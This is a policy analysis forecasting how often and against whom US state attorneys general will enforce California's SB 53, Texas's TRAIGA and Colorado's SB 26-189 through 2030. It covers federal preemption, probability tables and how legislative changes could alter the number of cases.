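Congressional preemption is probably the largest threat to SB 53. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would displace state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft covers laws related to AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). That description fits SB 53 well, TRAIGA only in part, and Colorado's notices to job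 applicants and tenants much less well. If such a bill passed in 2027, it would rule out new SB 53 cases for most of the time through 2030.

The Justice Department joined xAI's case in Colorado and then backed the company in court against Minnesota's ban on nudification tools (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). EPIC has contested every federal move to preempt state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

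So far, courts have mostly left the states' laws in force. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that a judge refused to block the Minnesota ban and that xAI appealed. In California, a judge refused to block the law on disclosing training data, and that case is also on appeal, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. But the Minnesota judge relied mainly on xAI's delay. The company sued three months after the law passed and only days before it took effect, so a developer that sues promptly could do better.

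Colorado's replacement law is less vulnerable to xAI's legal challenge than the original was because it drops the duties on algorithmic discrimination, which makes many of the company's claims moot, according to the National Law Review. But Davis Polk, a law firm, writes that the January 1 start depends on the attorney general finishing the rules by then. The legislature has also already replaced one AI law under pressure from business.

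The forecasts assume that SB 53 faces a yearly risk of about 10% of being blocked, repealed or preempted before anyone uses it. The assumed risk is 5% for TRAIGA and 12% for SB 26-189. If *h* is the yearly rate of first actions and *d* the yearly rate of displacement, the chance of a first action within *t* years is

*h* / (*h* + *d*) × (1 − e^(−(*h* + *d*)*t*)).

For SB 53 over two years, this gives a chance of 0.24/0.34 × (1 − e^(−0.68)), or 35%. Without the risk of displacement, it would be 38%. The difference grows with time, and over four years the risk lowers the chance from about 61% to 52%.

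### The forecasts

All periods start on January 1, 2027. The Colorado figures assume the attorney general brings cases at half the usual rate in the first year, because the office has said it will focus on the worst violations while companies adjust.

| Outcome | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action under SB 53 | 20% (11–36%) | 35% (19–57%) | 52% (32–74%) |
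| First action under TRAIGA | 8% (4–16%) | 16% (8–29%) | 28% (15–47%) |
| First action under SB 26-189 | 4% (2–8%) | 11% (6–21%) | 21% (12–37%) |
| Final penalty under SB 53 | 5% (2–10%) | 13% (6–25%) | 30% (15–45%) |
| Final penalty under TRAIGA | 1% (0–3%) | 4% (1–9%) | 11% (5–22%) |
| Final penalty under SB 26-189 | 1% (0–3%) | 4% (2–10%) | 10% (5–20%) |
| New AI suit by California, any law | 60% (40–80%) | 80% (60–95%) | 95% (85–99%) |
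| New AI suit by Texas, any law | 50% (30–70%) | 75% (50–90%) | 90% (75–98%) |
| New AI suit by Colorado, any law | 35% (20–50%) | 55% (35–75%) | 80% (60–92%) |

The ranges for first actions come from halving and doubling the estimated rate. The other ranges are judgments. If enforcement of each of the three laws is independent, there is about an even chance of a first action under at least one of them by the end of 2028.

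Penalties will come well after the first enforcement actions. Of the seven first actions under the privacy and biometric statutes, only California's and Connecticut's came with a payment. The Texas biometric case took 29 months to produce one, and the other four had produced none by May 2026. AI developers can afford to litigate for years, and they have more reason to, because the first ruling on a new statute will affect every later case.

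The "any law" figures start from the fourteen states that sued AI companies in 2026. At that pace, a typical state has about a 30% chance of suing one in a given year. Colorado's figure is slightly higher because its chatbot law takes effect in January. California and Texas have already sued OpenAI, so their figures cover only further suits.

California is most likely to bring its first SB 53 claim in its existing case against OpenAI. The lawsuit lets the state obtain internal documents, which may show whether OpenAI followed its published safety framework. If they show it did not, the state could add an SB 53 claim. The first action could instead be against another developer, since the California Attorney General's Office has said it is monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws more broadly. Attorney General Bonta has little financial reason to hurry. Xinhua reports that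 California is already seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, plus any profits from the alleged violations. The total could easily exceed SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

**TRAIGA.** Texas could still add a TRAIGA claim to its OpenAI suit, but it would have to prove intent. That would be easier against a small company whose app exists to make illegal sexual images, because the company's marketing might show what it intended. A case against a clinic that never tells patients it uses AI would be even easier, but it would bring much less publicity.

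Colorado's first case under SB 26-189 will most likely be a settlement in 2028 or later with a large employer, lender or landlord that gave no notices and then ignored a letter from the state. The new attorney general, Jena Griswold, could bring a case sooner by choosing a company that knowingly broke the law, because her office would not have to offer it a cure period.

### Why the estimates could be too low or too high

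The pace of enforcement in 2026 is the best reason to expect more of it. States brought fifteen AI actions in eleven months, more than the thirteen they brought under all 21 privacy and biometric statutes in almost three years. State lawyers have copied each other's complaints, and some have hired private firms on contingency. Once a state has paid for a large case against an AI developer, adding a claim under a new statute costs little. If these factors doubled the enforcement rate for SB 53, the chance of a first action by the end of 2028 would rise from 35% to 57%.

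But the same fifteen actions are also the best reason to expect less enforcement of AI laws. Attorneys general had strong public support, well-known defendants and serious alleged harms, and they still used older laws. Texas could have used TRAIGA but didn't. As long as the older laws work, an attorney general gains little from testing a new one. Staff are also limited, so the lawyers on California's OpenAI case have less time for an SB 53 investigation. A cautious office might also avoid an AI statute to stay out of a fight with the Justice Department.

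The evidence that attorneys general show restraint is more relevant to AI laws, because it concerns which law an office chooses as well as whether it acts. The forecasts are therefore high for AI suits in general and much lower for suits under AI laws. This could change quickly if judges rule that a chatbot's design is not deceptive, or that OpenAI's tests are not a public nuisance, because attorneys general would then need the newer laws more.

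### What lawyers predicted

Published predictions about state AI enforcement rarely include probabilities, but some have proved fairly accurate. In February 2026, just after Kentucky sued Character.AI, the lawyer Joanna Forster expected "a kind of crescendo effect" in the following months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026). States brought fourteen more AI actions by the end of November. Another lawyer, Kristen Mathews, expected efforts to protect young people to have the largest effect on the chatbot industry. This fits most of the suits, though not California's, which is about hacking.

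Bloomberg Government also reports Forster's prediction that more chatbot laws would let attorneys general or private individuals sue directly, instead of relying on privacy and consumer protection theories. If states pass such laws, suits under new statutes would likely be more common than the forecasts here assume. By contrast, PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (July 2026) told companies that their more immediate risk may come from existing laws. Every suit since then whose claims are known was brought under existing laws.

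### Who will attorneys general sue?

Fifteen of the sixteen AI actions so far were against companies with widely used chatbots, and twelve of those were against OpenAI. About 80% of AI actions in 2027 and 2028 will probably be against makers of consumer chatbots and image generators. OpenAI should remain the most common target, but its share should fall as states finish with the Hugging Face incident and look at other developers. Executives also face some risk. Florida and Texas both named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety, seeks sweeping reforms*, Smalley (2026) calls Texas's decision to name him unusual.

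Most of the remaining actions will probably concern exaggerated claims about what an AI product can do, as in the Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies. An investigator can compare an advertisement with test results without examining how the model works, so a smaller software company is a realistic target if it advertises an accuracy rate it cannot support.

Companies that sell screening software to employers and landlords face less risk, and the employers and landlords face even less. If 5,000 Colorado organizations failed to give the required notices and the attorney general brought one case a year, their average yearly risk would be 0.02%, about a fifteenth of the estimated rate for data brokers in California. The risk would be higher for a large company with many complaints against it and almost zero for a landlord with ten apartments.

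### Duties that will probably go unenforced

The quality of internal risk assessments is the clearest example. SB 53 lets each developer decide how to assess catastrophic risk, so a weak assessment may break no rule. Even when it does, the state needs experts to show that a competent developer would have reached a different conclusion. The chance that California will penalize a developer by the end of 2030 solely for a poor assessment is probably below 5%. A false statement about an assessment is much easier to prove and far more likely to lead to a case.

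Colorado has removed part of this problem by leaving impact assessments out of its replacement law. The remaining requirements are mostly notices, explanations and records. A missing notice is easy to spot, but only the employer knows whether its explanation of a rejection is accurate. The state will probably find record-keeping violations only when it is already investigating a company for something else.

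TRAIGA's ban on intentional discrimination will probably go unenforced too. A rejected applicant rarely knows how the software treated other people, let alone what the company intended. Companies may still obey these rules because their lawyers tell them to, or because customers ask for proof of compliance in contracts.

### Which changes to the laws would matter?

| Change | Likely effect on public cases | Confidence |
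|---|---|---|
| Private right of action with fixed damages | At least ten times as many under Colorado's law; few more under SB 53 | High for Colorado, low for SB 53 |
| Earmarked funds for lawyers | About one more case a year for every two lawyers | Moderate |
| Dedicated agency | About twice as many, plus small cases over missed filings | Moderate |
| Mandatory reporting | 1.5 to 2 times as many if the threshold is low | Moderate |
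| No cure period | 1.1 to 1.3 times as many | Low |

A private right of action would matter most in Colorado. Illinois residents have filed thousands of biometric suits, while the Texas attorney general has filed two under a similar law. Rejected applicants and tenants would form large classes, as fingerprinted workers did in Illinois. Suits might not increase immediately, because they took years to pick up in Illinois, but lawyers now know how to bring such cases. A private right of action would matter less under SB 53, which mainly regulates documents and rare incidents, because few people could show that a violation had affected them.

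If the state funded four lawyers to work only on SB 26-189, and they matched the rate of California's privacy enforcers, they would bring roughly two cases a year. Because investigations often take two years, the funding might raise the chance of a first action by the end of 2028 from 11% to about 40%. The money would have to be earmarked, or the attorney general could spend it on more urgent suits.

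CalPrivacy, California's privacy agency, has recently brought more CCPA cases than the attorney general, but much of the difference may come from its larger staff. Its clearest advantage is that it takes small cases. A better comparison will soon be possible because, as Zweifel-Keegan points out, California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law. CalPrivacy can enforce the California rules, although they cover fewer organizations than Colorado's law.

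Reporting helps most when a company has little room to decide that an event does not count. Connecticut, for example, receives far more breach notices, which companies must file, than privacy complaints. California, New York and Illinois require incident reports from frontier developers, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But the Hugging Face break-in shows how much a high reporting threshold can exclude. Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to the Taiwanese news article *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). With an audit, an attorney general could learn whether a company kept its promises without needing a subpoena or a whistleblower.

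Removing a cure period would probably add the fewest cases. Connecticut and Oregon did not quickly bring more cases after their mandatory cure periods ended. The larger effect may be on companies the state never contacts. They could no longer safely wait for a notice before complying, so even a small chance of a case would give them a reason to comply from the start.
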